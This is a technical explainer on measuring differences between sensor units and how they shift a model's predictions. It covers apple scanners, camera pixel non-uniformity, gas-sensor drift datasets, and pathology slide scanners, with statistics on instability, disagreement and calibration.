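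She scans the tile five times with each unit, lifting the scanner and putting it back between scans. If she left it in place, the effect of that one placement would be the same in all five readings and would be mistaken for a property of the unit.

The 40 scans need a random order. Suppose the readings rise by 0.02 per scan because the tile is warming up. If she finished each unit before starting the next, eight identical units would appear to differ with a standard deviation of about 0.24. In random order, most of the warming effect shows up as scatter between repeat scans of the same unit instead. Scanning all eight units in each of five rounds, with a new random order each time, is better still because she can then see and remove any change between rounds.

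The readings, in per cent of the detector's full scale, average about 60. She analyses them with a one-way random-effects model, in which each reading is the overall mean plus a deviation for the unit plus a deviation for the single scan. "Random effects" means that the eight units stand for the thousands that the maker has sold. The analysis produces two mean squares:

- The within-unit mean square pools the scatter of each unit's five readings around that unit's own average. Here it is 0.04, which estimates the repeat variance, so the repeat standard deviation is √0.04 = 0.20.
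- The between-unit mean square is five times the variance of the eight averages, here 0.49. Each average still contains some repeat scatter, so the expected value of this mean square is the repeat variance plus five times the unit variance.

The unit variance is therefore (0.49 − 0.04)/5 = 0.09, and the unit standard deviation is 0.30.

Averaging more scans reduces the variation between scans by the same unit (standard deviation 0.20) but not the variation between units (0.30). Even with unlimited scans, the difference between two randomly chosen units would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.30, or 0.42. A single scan by a randomly chosen unit has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.36. In OIML's terms, 0.20 describes repeatability and 0.36 describes reproducibility when the unit changes but the operator, tile and room stay the same.

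The estimate of 0.30 for the unit standard deviation is very uncertain. If the unit deviations follow a normal distribution, the between-unit mean square, multiplied by 7 and divided by its expected value, follows a chi-squared distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of units. This gives a 95 per cent interval for the unit standard deviation of about 0.19 to 0.63. More repeat scans of the same units would barely narrow it, since even if each unit's average were known exactly, eight units with a standard deviation of 0.30 would give an interval of 0.20 to 0.61. Thirty units with the same mean squares would give an interval of 0.23 to 0.41, so an engineer with time for more scans should usually scan more units. If batches differ strongly, even these intervals are too narrow, because units from the same batch are not independent. A larger trial can estimate the batch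 variance separately.

In a small trial, the between-unit mean square can fall below the within-unit mean square, which makes the estimated unit variance negative. Analysts usually report zero along with an upper limit, since real differences may have gone undetected.

### Why one tile is not enough

A unit that reads 60.30 on a tile where the average unit reads 60.00 may have an offset of 0.30 or a gain that is 0.5 per cent too high. Readings at other light levels distinguish between the two.

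| Average unit's reading | Unit with an offset of 0.30 | Unit with gain 0.5 per cent too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dark) | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 20.30 | 20.10 |
| 60 | 60.30 | 60.30 |
| 90 | 90.30 | 90.45 |

The engineer therefore repeats the experiment with grey tiles, and again with the lamp off and the window covered, then fits a line to each unit's readings. The levels have to be far apart. With five scans per tile and a repeat standard deviation of 0.20, two tiles at 55 and 60 would give each unit's gain with a standard error of 2.5 per cent, too large to detect a 0.5 per cent difference. Tiles at 10 and 90 reduce the standard error to 0.16 per cent. A third level shows whether the response is a straight line. Light that leaks from the lamp to the detector inside the housing also acts as an offset, but the dark reading does not measure it because the lamp is off.

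The unit standard deviation depends on the light level. Suppose offsets vary between units with a standard deviation of 0.18, and gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.4 per cent. At a reading of 60, the unit standard deviation is √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.30, as in the example. It is about 0.20 at a reading of 20 and about 0.40 at 90. A data sheet that gives one number for sensor variability should therefore also state the light level it applies to.

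Deviations at neighbouring wavelengths are usually correlated, since a bright lamp raises them all. The engineer should keep each unit's full average spectrum, not just a standard deviation per wavelength, because the effect on a model's output depends on how the deviations combine.

### Pixels in a camera

Camera engineers face the same problem inside a single device, since each pixel is a small sensor with its own offset and gain. In the method EMVA prescribes, the engineer normally removes the lens and lights the chip evenly. She takes two images at each of at least 50 light levels between darkness and saturation.

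Comparing the two images separates random noise, which changes from one image to the next, from the fixed pattern of differences between pixels. The engineer subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, which cancels the fixed pattern. After a correction for any change in overall brightness, half the average squared difference is the variance of the *temporal noise*. Subtracting this from the total variance across the pixels leaves the variance of the fixed pattern.

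Two light levels then separate offset from gain, as with the tiles. *Dark signal non-uniformity* (DSNU) is the standard deviation of the pixels' offsets, which the engineer measures in darkness. *Photo response non-uniformity* (PRNU) is the relative standard deviation of their gains:

PRNU = √(s₅₀² − s_dark²) / (μ₅₀ − μ_dark)

Here s₅₀ and s_dark are the standard deviations across pixels at half of saturation and in darkness, and μ₅₀ and μ_dark are the average signals at those levels. The subtraction assumes that a pixel's offset and gain are uncorrelated. That may not hold for whole scanners, where a hotter lamp could raise both, so fitting a line to each unit is safer.

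Under the EMVA standard, engineers doing a detailed analysis average many images, typically 100 to 500, and then subtract the noise variance divided by the number of images. This is the same correction as the 0.04/5 in the tile experiment. For example, a simulated camera in the standard has a conversion factor of 0.1 output steps per electron, electronic noise of 30 electrons and a PRNU of 0.5 per cent. When light frees 10,000 electrons per pixel, the signal is 1,000 steps above darkness, the temporal noise is about 10.4 steps and the gain differences between pixels contribute 5 steps. Averaging 100 images cuts the temporal noise to about 1 step but does not change the 5 steps from gain differences.

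These figures describe pixels within one camera, and can be precise because there are so many pixels. With a million pixels, the relative standard error of the noise variance is √(2/1,000,000), or 0.14 per cent. For the between-unit mean square of eight scanners, the same formula with 7 in place of a million gives 53 per cent. A data sheet can comply with the standard by reporting the required measurements from just one camera, though its publisher must state whether the data are typical, guaranteed or from a single unit. A low PRNU is therefore no evidence that two cameras agree. Under the EMVA standard, engineers also filter out gradual changes across the chip before calculating DSNU and PRNU, because uneven lighting causes similar changes. The two figures therefore don't capture differences in gradual shading between cameras.

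The method is still useful for comparing units. An engineer can run it several times on each of eight cameras and apply the random-effects analysis to their offset, gain and noise. The engineer should test all eight on the same bench. According to EMVA, the absolute calibration of the light is typically accurate to between 3 and 5 per cent, so two laboratories could report quantum efficiencies that differ by several per cent for the same camera. On one bench, that error is common to all units and cancels from their relative differences. The linear method needs raw data, without sharpening or noise removal. EMVA's companion document, the General release, covers cameras whose response is not linear.

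### Low-cost air-quality sensors

Cities and residents' groups use cheap gas sensors to measure pollution far from official monitoring stations. *Air quality* (2021), technical specification CEN/TS 17660-1 from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), sets out how to test these sensors for gases such as ozone and nitrogen dioxide. The laboratory first measures response time, repeatability and departures from a linear response in a sealed chamber with controlled gas, temperature and humidity. An extended set of tests covers drift, interference from other gases and the effects of weather. Field tests follow at an air-quality monitoring station.

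Repeat measurements are harder with gas sensors than with tiles, because a reading can depend on the gas present earlier. CEN counts two measurements as independent only if at least four response times separate them. Readings taken closer together would be too similar, so the repeat variance would be too small.

The plan provides for several replicate sensor systems, so a laboratory can calculate a *between-unit uncertainty*. A common calculation in air-quality work uses two units side by side in the same air. The laboratory squares the difference between their readings for each hour, averages the squares, halves the result and takes the square root. The same arithmetic applied to two camera images cancels the fixed pattern, but here any fixed difference between the two units remains in the result.

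Suppose unit B always reads 4 micrograms per cubic metre above unit A, and each has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The average squared difference is 4² + 2² + 2² = 24, and the between-unit uncertainty is the square root of half that, or about 3.5. Reporting the mean difference and the scatter around it separately is more useful, because this figure combines a constant offset, which a correction could remove, with noise, which averaging reduces.

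A month of hourly data gives about 720 differences, but they all come from the same two units, which leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the standard deviation between units. The upper end of its 95 per cent interval is then about 32 times the estimate, and with three units it is still about 6 times. In outdoor air, humidity and temperature also change along with the pollution, so two units' readings can differ because one unit responds more strongly to damp air. The chamber tests are needed to find out which influence is responsible.

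### Unit differences and instrument drift

Comparing two units once does not show how long a difference between them will last. Suppose unit A reads the tile at 60.0 in January and 60.6 in July, while unit B reads it at 60.4 both times. B is higher than A by 0.4 in January but lower by 0.2 in July. Since B's reading has not changed, the tile probably has not either, and the simplest explanation is that A has drifted. An engineer who tested both units only in July would mistake the 0.2 difference for a permanent one.

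To detect this, CEN compares the average reading at zero gas and at the highest test level over a period of up to 90 days. If the zero reading rises from 0 to 3 while the top reading falls from 200 to 193, the offset has drifted by +3 and the gain has fallen by 5 per cent, because the span between the two readings has shrunk from 200 to 190. The second part of the specification, *Air quality*, covers particulate matter and does not account for stability over time when classifying sensors.

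Ninety days is short for a device that stays in use for years. The *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012), from Alexander Vergara's group, covers 36 months, with data for only 23 of them. The group measured six gases, taking 13,910 measurements with the same sixteen metal-oxide sensors, which are heated devices whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with their surface. Fonollosa and colleagues explain that the array had four copies of each of four sensor types and the group kept the gas flow and heater voltage constant.

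Differences between the four copies during one measurement reflect differences between the units, plus any contribution from their separate readout channels. If one copy responds differently to the same gas at the same concentration two years later, the instrument has probably drifted. But if all sixteen sensors change together, the cause may be the gas supply. Fonollosa and colleagues report that an experimental error made concentrations lower than planned in a few measurements, mainly in month 21.

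The mix of gases also changed over time. Ammonia made up 16 per cent of the measurements in months 1 and 2 but 43 per cent in the next batch, and there were only five toluene measurements between months 3 and 16. An average over all measurements would therefore shift even if no sensor had aged. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) adjusts for this by predicting the sensor response from the gas and its concentration, though the adjustment can remove only the effects of recorded variables. It then tests whether the remaining deviations differ from those in a stable reference period.

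Fonollosa and colleagues say the group injected the gases in random order. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the public files give each measurement's batch, gas and processed features, but not its time.

A similar claim about another dataset from Vergara and colleagues, published in 2013, turned out to be misleading. The dataset contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases in a wind tunnel over 16 months, and many researchers have used it to test gas-recognition software. The original description mentions "a random order", but in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) read the recording times from the file names and found that Vergara's group had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, and never alternated gases from one trial to the next. Because the sensors drifted between blocks, each gas acquired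 its own typical baseline.

To see how much this mattered, Dennler and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. It named the correct gas in 94.3 per cent of trials, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among ten gases. They then subtracted each trial's starting value, the standard remedy for drift. Five seconds into the trial, still well before the gas was released, the classifier again did clearly better than chance, because the baseline also moved within trials, and did so differently in different blocks.

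They also tried a cleaner subset, which contained three gases that the group had recorded close together and left out the sensor that drifted most. After they subtracted the starting value, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33 per cent until the gas arrived, then rose to just over 60 per cent. A valid test should show this pattern, and the result suggests that published accuracies near 100 per cent were too high. The size of the overestimate is less clear, because the sensors in this subset sat to one side of the main gas stream and probably received less gas.

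The wind tunnel also shows why it is hard to compare units. Its nine modules shared the same design, but each stood at a fixed place across the air stream. Long-term drift was strongest near the centre line, where the gas was most concentrated, and Dennler and colleagues suggest that exposure to the gas may have caused it. A difference between two modules could therefore come from manufacture, position or past exposure. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses this dataset and argues that identical hardware makes it possible to isolate drift, but modules built from the same parts can still respond differently. The paper also counts weaker signals farther from the gas source as drift, although a sensor should read lower there because the gas is less concentrated.

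Recording units on different days causes the same kind of confusion. The Twin Gas Sensor Arrays dataset contains 640 recordings from five units of one design. According to *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* (2026), both hardware variations and different recording days contributed to the differences between the units' signals. If no two units are recorded on the same day, no calculation can fully separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of the day.

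A sound design would have randomised the gas, concentration, wind speed and heater voltage from trial to trial, tested all units in every session, and rotated the units through the positions. Dennler and colleagues' first recommendation is to also measure a reference gas at short intervals, so that any change in its reading reveals drift directly. Where flushing out each gas takes too long for full randomisation, they recommend recording several separate blocks for each setting and keeping training and test data in different blocks. They also ask for the temperature, humidity and exact time of every recording to be logged.

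For the scanners, this means bringing the same eight units back every month, scanning the same tiles in a new random order and storing the raw spectra with the time of each scan. The analysis then includes terms for the unit, the month and their combination. The month term captures changes that all units share, such as those from a yellowing tile, and the combination term captures differences in how the units drift. A few tiles kept in a dark cupboard between yearly checks help distinguish yellowing tiles from eight lamps ageing at the same rate.

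## Measuring how sensor differences change a model's outputs

A difference between two units' signals may or may not change the result a customer reads. Suppose a simple model estimates sugar by subtracting the reading at one wavelength from the reading at another and multiplying the difference by 20. If unit B reads 0.02 too high at both wavelengths, the errors cancel and the estimate stays the same. If B reads 0.02 too high at only one of them, the estimate moves by 0.4 per cent sugar. A learned model can combine a hundred wavelengths in more complicated ways, so measurements of a tile can't show how much a difference between units matters. The engineer has to run the model on signals that different units recorded from the same apples.

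### Paired capture

*Paired capture* means recording the same objects with several sensors, so that differences in the data come from the sensors. The engineer does this for the apple scanner as follows.

1. She fixes the model. The units store raw spectra, and she later runs them all through one copy of f₁ on one computer. If the units ran their own software and one of them received an update halfway through, model drift would enter the comparison.
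2. She collects apples like those that customers scan, and adds some from a badly stored lot so that about half are browned. She does not pick out borderline apples. They cause most of the disagreements, so too many of them would exaggerate the effect of the sensors.
3. She scans each apple with every unit within a few minutes, always at the same marked spot, and changes the order of the units at random from apple to apple.
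4. She scans each apple a second time with one of the units, after lifting the scanner and putting it back. These repeats are the baseline, because they show how often the result changes when the unit stays the same.
5. She cuts the apples open to find the true answers, then runs the model on all the stored spectra.

Suppose she has tested 2,000 apples with units A to E and repeated the scans on unit A. The accuracy of the browning flag ranges from 91.6 to 92.3 per cent across the five units. The units can still disagree on individual apples, just as two model versions with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

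*Instability* is the share of objects whose outcome depends on the device. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, call a prediction unstable if the model is right with at least one device and clearly wrong with at least one other. Here the predictions for 140 apples are unstable, so the instability is 7.0 per cent.

The *pairwise disagreement* between two units is the share of apples for which the model gives different flags. It averages 3.4 per cent over the ten pairs of units. But unit A's two scans of the same apple also lead to different flags 2.0 per cent of the time, so more than half of the disagreement would appear even if every customer used unit A. Subtracting this baseline leaves 1.4 percentage points. As with retraining, this remainder is not the share of apples affected by the differences between units. The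 subtraction also assumes that the other units are as repeatable as unit A. Repeating the scans on every unit would remove the need for that assumption.

For sugar, the engineer subtracts unit A's result from unit B's for each apple. Suppose these differences have a mean of 0.40 per cent sugar and a standard deviation of 0.18, while the differences between unit A's own repeats have a standard deviation of 0.14. Removing the repeat noise leaves a scatter of √(0.18² − 0.14²), or about 0.11, because B's deviation from A varies with the apple, for instance with its colour or skin. The maker could correct the mean difference by subtracting 0.40 from B's results, but the 0.11 would remain.

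Finally, the engineer checks each unit's browning probabilities separately. She groups the apples by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share that turned out brown. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. Her test set has a much higher share of browned apples than a packing shed does, so before calculating the error she reweights the apples to match the shed's proportions. Otherwise every unit would look miscalibrated.

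This check can reveal a problem that a common performance measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), misses. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen browned apple a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so it depends only on the ranking. Suppose the model gives two browned apples probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 on unit A, and two sound apples 0.40 and 0.10. On unit B, the same four apples get 0.70, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05. The AUC is a perfect 1 on both units because the browned apples rank above the sound ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the model catches both browned apples on unit A but misses one on unit B.

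### Why instability grows with the number of devices

Suppose a randomly chosen unit leads to the right flag for a given apple with probability p, independently of the others. The apple is stable only if all n units lead to the right flag or all lead to the wrong one, so its chance of being unstable is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a borderline apple with p = 0.5, this chance is 50 per cent with two units, 75 per cent with three, 94 per cent with five and 99.8 per cent with ten.

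If 10 per cent of the apples have an equal chance of either of two results on each unit and the rest always get the same result, the measured instability is 5.0 per cent with two units, 9.4 per cent with five and 10.0 per cent with ten, even though the units are no more different from one another. Adding a unit can never reduce the figure. Instabilities of 5 per cent for product X and 9 per cent for product Y are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many units each test used. The baseline likewise depends on the number of repeats, so instability across five units should be compared with five repeats on one unit, not two repeats.

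Unlike instability, pairwise disagreement has the same expected value however many units take part. For an apple, that value is 2p(1 − p), and in the example it averages 5.0 per cent throughout. Reporting every pair is also useful because, with five units, one odd unit shows up as four high values out of ten. The highest value alone tends to rise with the number of units, for the same reason that instability does.

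A published instability can be converted approximately to an average pairwise figure. With three devices, the devices split two to one on every unstable object, so two of the three pairs differ and the average pairwise figure is exactly two thirds of the instability. With five devices, the split is either four to one, where four of the ten pairs differ, or three to two, where six do, so the average is between 40 and 60 per cent of the instability. In the apple test, the devices split four to one on 80 of the unstable apples and three to two on 60. Pairs therefore differed on an average of (80 × 4 + 60 × 6)/10 = 68 apples, which is the 3.4 per cent reported above.

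The conversion compares only whether answers are right or wrong. If a model has many possible outputs, two devices can lead to different wrong answers, which instability does not count. Cidon and colleagues leave these cases out because it is hard to say which of two wrong labels is worse, but a full disagreement rate includes them.

### Phones and watches

Researchers working with motion sensors encountered the problem early. A phone or watch measures acceleration, and a model uses the readings to infer whether the user is walking, cycling or climbing stairs. *Smart Devices are Different* (2015), by Allan Stisen and colleagues, noted that such models often did much worse on large numbers of devices than in published research, and attributed this partly to differences in hardware and operating systems. The public dataset *Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* (2015) contains almost 44 million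 readings from phones and watches. Its description stresses the variety of device models and of the ways they are used, so the dataset mainly covers differences between products. A single phone can also vary, because its sampling rate can fluctuate with the load on its processor, according to *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training to Address Software and Hardware Heterogeneities* (2018).

Cidon and colleagues did an early study of the problem for cameras. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains: an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and one each from LG, HTC and Motorola. The experiment therefore compares products, not units of one product. The screen showed 1,537 images of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed them. The researchers repeated this from five angles and took 68,125 photos in total. They labelled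 the photos using one copy of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, with its parameters fixed, and checked the labels by hand.

Accuracy was between 59 and 64 per cent on every phone, but 14 to 17 per cent of the images were unstable. By the conversion above, the model was right on one phone and wrong on the other for between 5.6 and 10.2 per cent of the images in an average pair of phones.

Some of this instability would occur with a single phone. The Samsung took two photos of a water bottle one second apart, with nobody touching it, and the classifier labeled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Cidon and colleagues also compared photos that each phone took from the five angles, and found much less instability than between phones. Changing the angle alters the picture, so this comparison should overstate the ordinary variation between repeats. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude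 that differences between phones matter. The size of the effect is less certain for other settings because the phones photographed a screen, so the images also recorded its pixels and limited brightness range.

To look for causes, the researchers changed one processing step at a time. They tested compression and image processing using raw photos from the iPhone and the Samsung. To test the processor, they ran the classifier on five other phones using stored images. The last column of the table uses the same conversion as before.

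| What differed | Versions compared | Instability (per cent) | Average pair, right versus wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phone | 5 | 14–17 | 5.6–10.2 |
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 3 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 4 | 9.66 | 4.8–6.4 |
| Image-processing software | 2 | 14.11 | 14.11 |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Compression hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 per cent across the three JPEG qualities, but it changed whether many individual photos were labelled correctly. The processors had no visible effect. The 0.64 per cent difference between phones arose because two of them decoded JPEG files slightly differently from the other three. When the researchers used PNG files, which need no such decoding, all five phones gave identical answers.

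The result for image-processing software is harder to interpret. A phone's image processor corrects colour, removes noise and fills in the missing colours at each pixel. Researchers cannot fully access this step on phones, so Cidon and colleagues used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins. They concluded that image processing may explain a large part of the instability between phones, because the instability between the two programs, 14.11 per cent, was close to the overall figure for phones. But this test compared two versions, while the phone test compared five. The two programs differed more than an average pair of phones did, so they are probably not typical of phone image processing. Accuracy was also almost five percentage points lower with Photoshop than with ImageMagick.

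In another experiment, Cidon and colleagues saved raw photos from the iPhone and the Samsung and converted them all with one program. Instability fell by only 11.5 per cent of its original value. They suggest that the phones may have processed even the "raw" files to some extent. If the phones did not, the lenses and sensor chips must contribute more to instability than the software test implies.

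The classifier had low confidence on most unstable photos, both when its answer was right and when it was wrong. A maker could therefore ask customers to repeat a scan whenever the model's confidence is low. This would not catch every case, because on some photos the classifier was very confident with one phone and unsure with another.

### Microscope slide scanners

Much of the recent evidence comes from pathology. A laboratory stains thin slices of tissue and mounts them on glass slides, and a scanner makes large digital images of the slides. The slides suit paired capture because they change little between scans.

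In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced a dataset of the same name. They scanned 48 slides on five scanners of different models and cut ten matching regions from each slide, which gave 480 tissue samples and 2,400 images. When they plotted the colours of all the images together, the scanners overlapped heavily because variation between tissues hid the differences between scanners. After they subtracted one reference scanner's values for each sample, the other scanners separated clearly, except for one whose colours stayed close to the reference.

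Ryu and colleagues measure consistency with the *Dice score*. The model marks an area of each image, for example the cancer, and the score is twice the overlap between two marked areas divided by the sum of their sizes. If the model marks an area of 100 units on one scanner's image and an area of 80 wholly inside it on another's, the score is 160/180, or 89 per cent. They calculate the score for all ten pairs of scanners and report the average and the minimum. For a model with no special training against scanner differences, the average was 84.9 per cent and the minimum 75.6. The average can be compared with tests on other numbers of scanners because it is taken over pairs, whereas the minimum can only stay the same or fall as scanners are added.

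The dataset has only one image per sample and scanner, so it provides no baseline of repeat scans, and small errors in aligning the images would lower the scores even if the scanners were identical. The scores are also less precise than the 480 samples suggest, because the samples come from only 48 slides and regions of one slide resemble each other. The dataset is still useful for comparing methods on the same images. For instance, Hou and Huang (2026) used it in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* to test a correction that needs only one slide from the new scanner.

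Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled comparison described here, in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They tested 14 *foundation models*, which are large models that developers train on many images without one particular task in mind. Thirteen were pathology models and one was trained on everyday photographs. Each turns an image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which a much smaller model uses to predict, say, the grade of a tumour. The team scanned 384 breast-cancer slides, one per patient, on five scanners. They trained the small models for five prediction tasks on a separate public collection that included none of the test slides.

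Ranking performance stayed mostly the same. The more modern encoders had similar AUCs, with differences within the statistical uncertainty. For tumour grade, however, most encoders performed consistently worse on one scanner, a Grundium with half the magnification of the others.

Agreement on the diagnosis itself varied much more. Thiringer and colleagues measured it with *Fleiss' kappa*, which treats the five scanners as five people who each classify every slide:

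κ = (average pairwise agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and the task. Kappa is calculated from pairs of scanners, so it does not change systematically with the number of scanners, but it depends heavily on how common each class is. In the apple test, average agreement between units is 96.6 per cent. If the model flags half the apples, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.93. If it flags only 2 per cent with the same average agreement, chance agreement is 96.1 per cent and kappa is 0.13. The lowest value in the pathology study came from a task in which only 8.8 per cent of the test slides were positive, so part of the difference between tasks may come from differences in how common the classes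 are.

The predicted probabilities shifted between most pairs of scanners, even where the ranking survived. A hospital that sets a threshold of 0.5 on one scanner may therefore flag a different share of patients on another. Thiringer and colleagues call this a calibration shift, but they compared the scanners' probabilities with each other and not with the observed frequency of each outcome. Two further calculations would make the finding easier to interpret:

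- They fitted a curve that predicts one scanner's probability from another's, and took departures from the line of equality as a systematic shift. Such a curve flattens towards the average when individual slides scatter, even if neither scanner reads higher overall. Swapping the axes would separate the two effects, because a real shift changes direction and the flattening does not.
- Probabilities that match outcomes must average to the true share of positive slides. If two scanners' averages differ on the same slides, at least one scanner's probabilities are therefore wrong, and the known diagnoses would show which.

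Two of the study's five scanners were Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XR devices, which allowed a rare comparison between units of the same product. They agreed closely in nearly every test, and in the published example for tumour grade, the probabilities from the two units were almost identical. One encoder, Virchow, still separated the units slightly in its embeddings. Any noise from scanning a slide twice would also appear between these two units, so it can't explain the much larger differences between products. But one pair is very little evidence of the spread across a whole production run, for the reasons given in the section on unit variance.

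Comparing embeddings as well as predictions can reveal scanner effects without a particular medical task. Thiringer and colleagues used several measures, of which four compare scanners directly:

- *Cosine distance* measures the angle between the embeddings of one slide from two scanners. It is zero if they point in the same direction.
- The *nearest-neighbour match rate* is how often a slide's closest embedding from the other scanner belongs to the same slide. Between the low-magnification Grundium and the Philips scanner, it ranged from 25.8 per cent for the encoder Phikon-v2 to 81.8 per cent for CONCHv1.5.
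- *Mantel correlation* compares all the distances between slides on one scanner with the same distances on another.
- *Intersection over K* is the share of a slide's K nearest neighbours that all the scanners have in common. Like instability, it gets worse as scanners are added.

Low cosine distance between scanners can be misleading on its own. The encoder trained on everyday photographs had the lowest distances but was among the worst at matching slides, because it placed all the slides close together. Similarly, an apple scanner that always showed 12 per cent sugar would be perfectly consistent, regardless of how much sugar the apples contained.

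Another measure, the *coefficient of variation*, divides the standard deviation of a specimen's outputs across scanners by the size of their average. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) applied it to 323 lung-cancer specimens imaged with six different scanner models. The average coefficient on the test specimens was between 0.32 and 0.45 for five foundation models. It was only 0.12 to 0.17 when they compared two magnifications of one scanner model, so changing the scanner had more effect than changing the magnification.

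The coefficient of variation is a poor choice for these outputs, which were logits, the logarithms of the predicted odds. It divides the standard deviation by the mean, and the mean logit is close to zero when the predicted probabilities are close to 0.5. Outputs of −0.1 and 0.3 have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean of 0.1, so the coefficient is 2.0. Outputs of 3.9 and 4.3 are just as far apart, but their coefficient is 0.05. A few borderline specimens can therefore dominate the average coefficient. Reporting the standard deviation of the logits, or the share of specimens whose classification changes, would avoid this.

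### When scanner and laboratory differ together

PathoROB, a benchmark from Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, covers more models and hospitals but does not isolate the scanner. It tests 20 foundation models on images of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the *robustness index*, looks at the images whose embeddings lie closest to a given image. It counts neighbours with the same class but from another centre (SO), and neighbours with another class but from the same centre (OS):

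robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

With 60 neighbours of the same class from other centres and 20 of other classes from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Neighbours that share both class and centre, or neither, do not count. The index is near 1 when the embeddings group images by biology and near 0 when they group them by hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. These scores are not comparable with an earlier robustness index from *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), which can exceed 1.

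Kömen and colleagues found weaknesses in all 20 models and showed that poor robustness can lead to serious diagnostic errors. The cause could be any of several differences between hospitals. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocols. PathoROB therefore compares whole hospitals, not products or units of one product. A hospital can learn from a low index that a model may not transfer well, but not whether a new scanner would help.

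*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) compares the effects of scanner and stain using PLISM, a dataset of 46 types of human tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and imaged on seven different scanner models. Seven foundation models were each tested on finding the matching piece of tissue among 256 candidates. They succeeded in 75 to 98 per cent of cases when only the scanner changed and in 56 to 83 per cent when only the stain changed, so staining seems to matter more than the scanner in this dataset. The comparison is not quite fair, because each stain needs its own slice of tissue, and neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells.

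The harm from such differences also depends on the task. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tested ten foundation models under changes of both centre and scanner, again without separating their effects. Performance stayed high for detecting tumours in whole slides but fell clearly for classifying the type of tissue in small patches.

### Training models to be less sensitive

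Paired recordings can also help reduce the differences they reveal. The usual approach is to *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on extra examples, and to penalize it whenever it gives different outputs for two recordings of the same object. The second recording can come from another device or be an artificially altered copy of the first.

Cidon and colleagues tried both on photos from the iPhone and the Samsung. Ordinary fine-tuning left an instability of 7.2 per cent between the two phones. Adding a penalty based on paired photos reduced it to 3.9 per cent, and ten iPhone photos per class were enough to reduce it to 4.2 per cent. A variant that randomly distorted colour, contrast and compression needed no second phone and reduced instability from 6.6 to 4.5 per cent. The researchers describe the overall reduction as about 75 per cent, but their best result is 46 per cent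 lower than the instability left by ordinary fine-tuning.

Ryu and colleagues used a similar penalty and artificially altered colours to raise the average Dice score between scanners from 84.9 to 90.3 per cent and the minimum from 75.6 to 85.4 per cent. They had trained the model on images from only two of the five scanner models, so the benefit extended to scanners it had not seen in training. Strengthening the penalty beyond a certain point kept improving consistency but reduced accuracy on the original task, because the model could lower the penalty by giving the same uninformative output for every image.

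Carloni and colleagues' method guards against this by also pushing apart the embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. It lowered the coefficient of variation between scanners by 8 to 69 per cent, depending on the foundation model, without reducing AUC. Training on more scanner models helped, up to about five models. Including two similar models from the same manufacturer added little, so a maker with only a few devices available should choose ones that differ.

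*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* reports the broadest test of such training, on the seven foundation models from the PLISM comparison. During training, each model had to pick out the matching piece of tissue from candidates that all had the same scanner and stain, so only the tissue could identify the match. The models' PathoROB index rose from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Performance on most other tasks improved too, but the expected calibration error rose for four of the seven models, so a maker that trains its model this way has to recheck the probabilities on every device.

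## Separating the two effects when model and sensor change together

A new model version often ships with new hardware. Suppose the apple scanner's detector goes out of production, so the maker exchanges every customer's scanner for one with a different detector and a newly retrained model. The browning flag was right for 94 per cent of apples before the exchange and is right for 93 per cent after it. Both changes may have done slight harm, or a better model may have offset most of the harm from a worse detector. We can't tell which from the two accuracies, because no customer has had one change without the other. The exchange also took place between two harvests, so the apples themselves may have changed.

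Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help separate the two effects. *The ACROBAT 2022 Challenge* (2023), which reports on a competition in aligning microscope images of breast tissue, could not separate the scanner's effect on the results from that of the year of diagnosis, because one scanner had produced all the slide images made before 2015. Some statistical programs still return an answer when two variables are perfectly aligned, because they drop one and attribute the whole change to the other.

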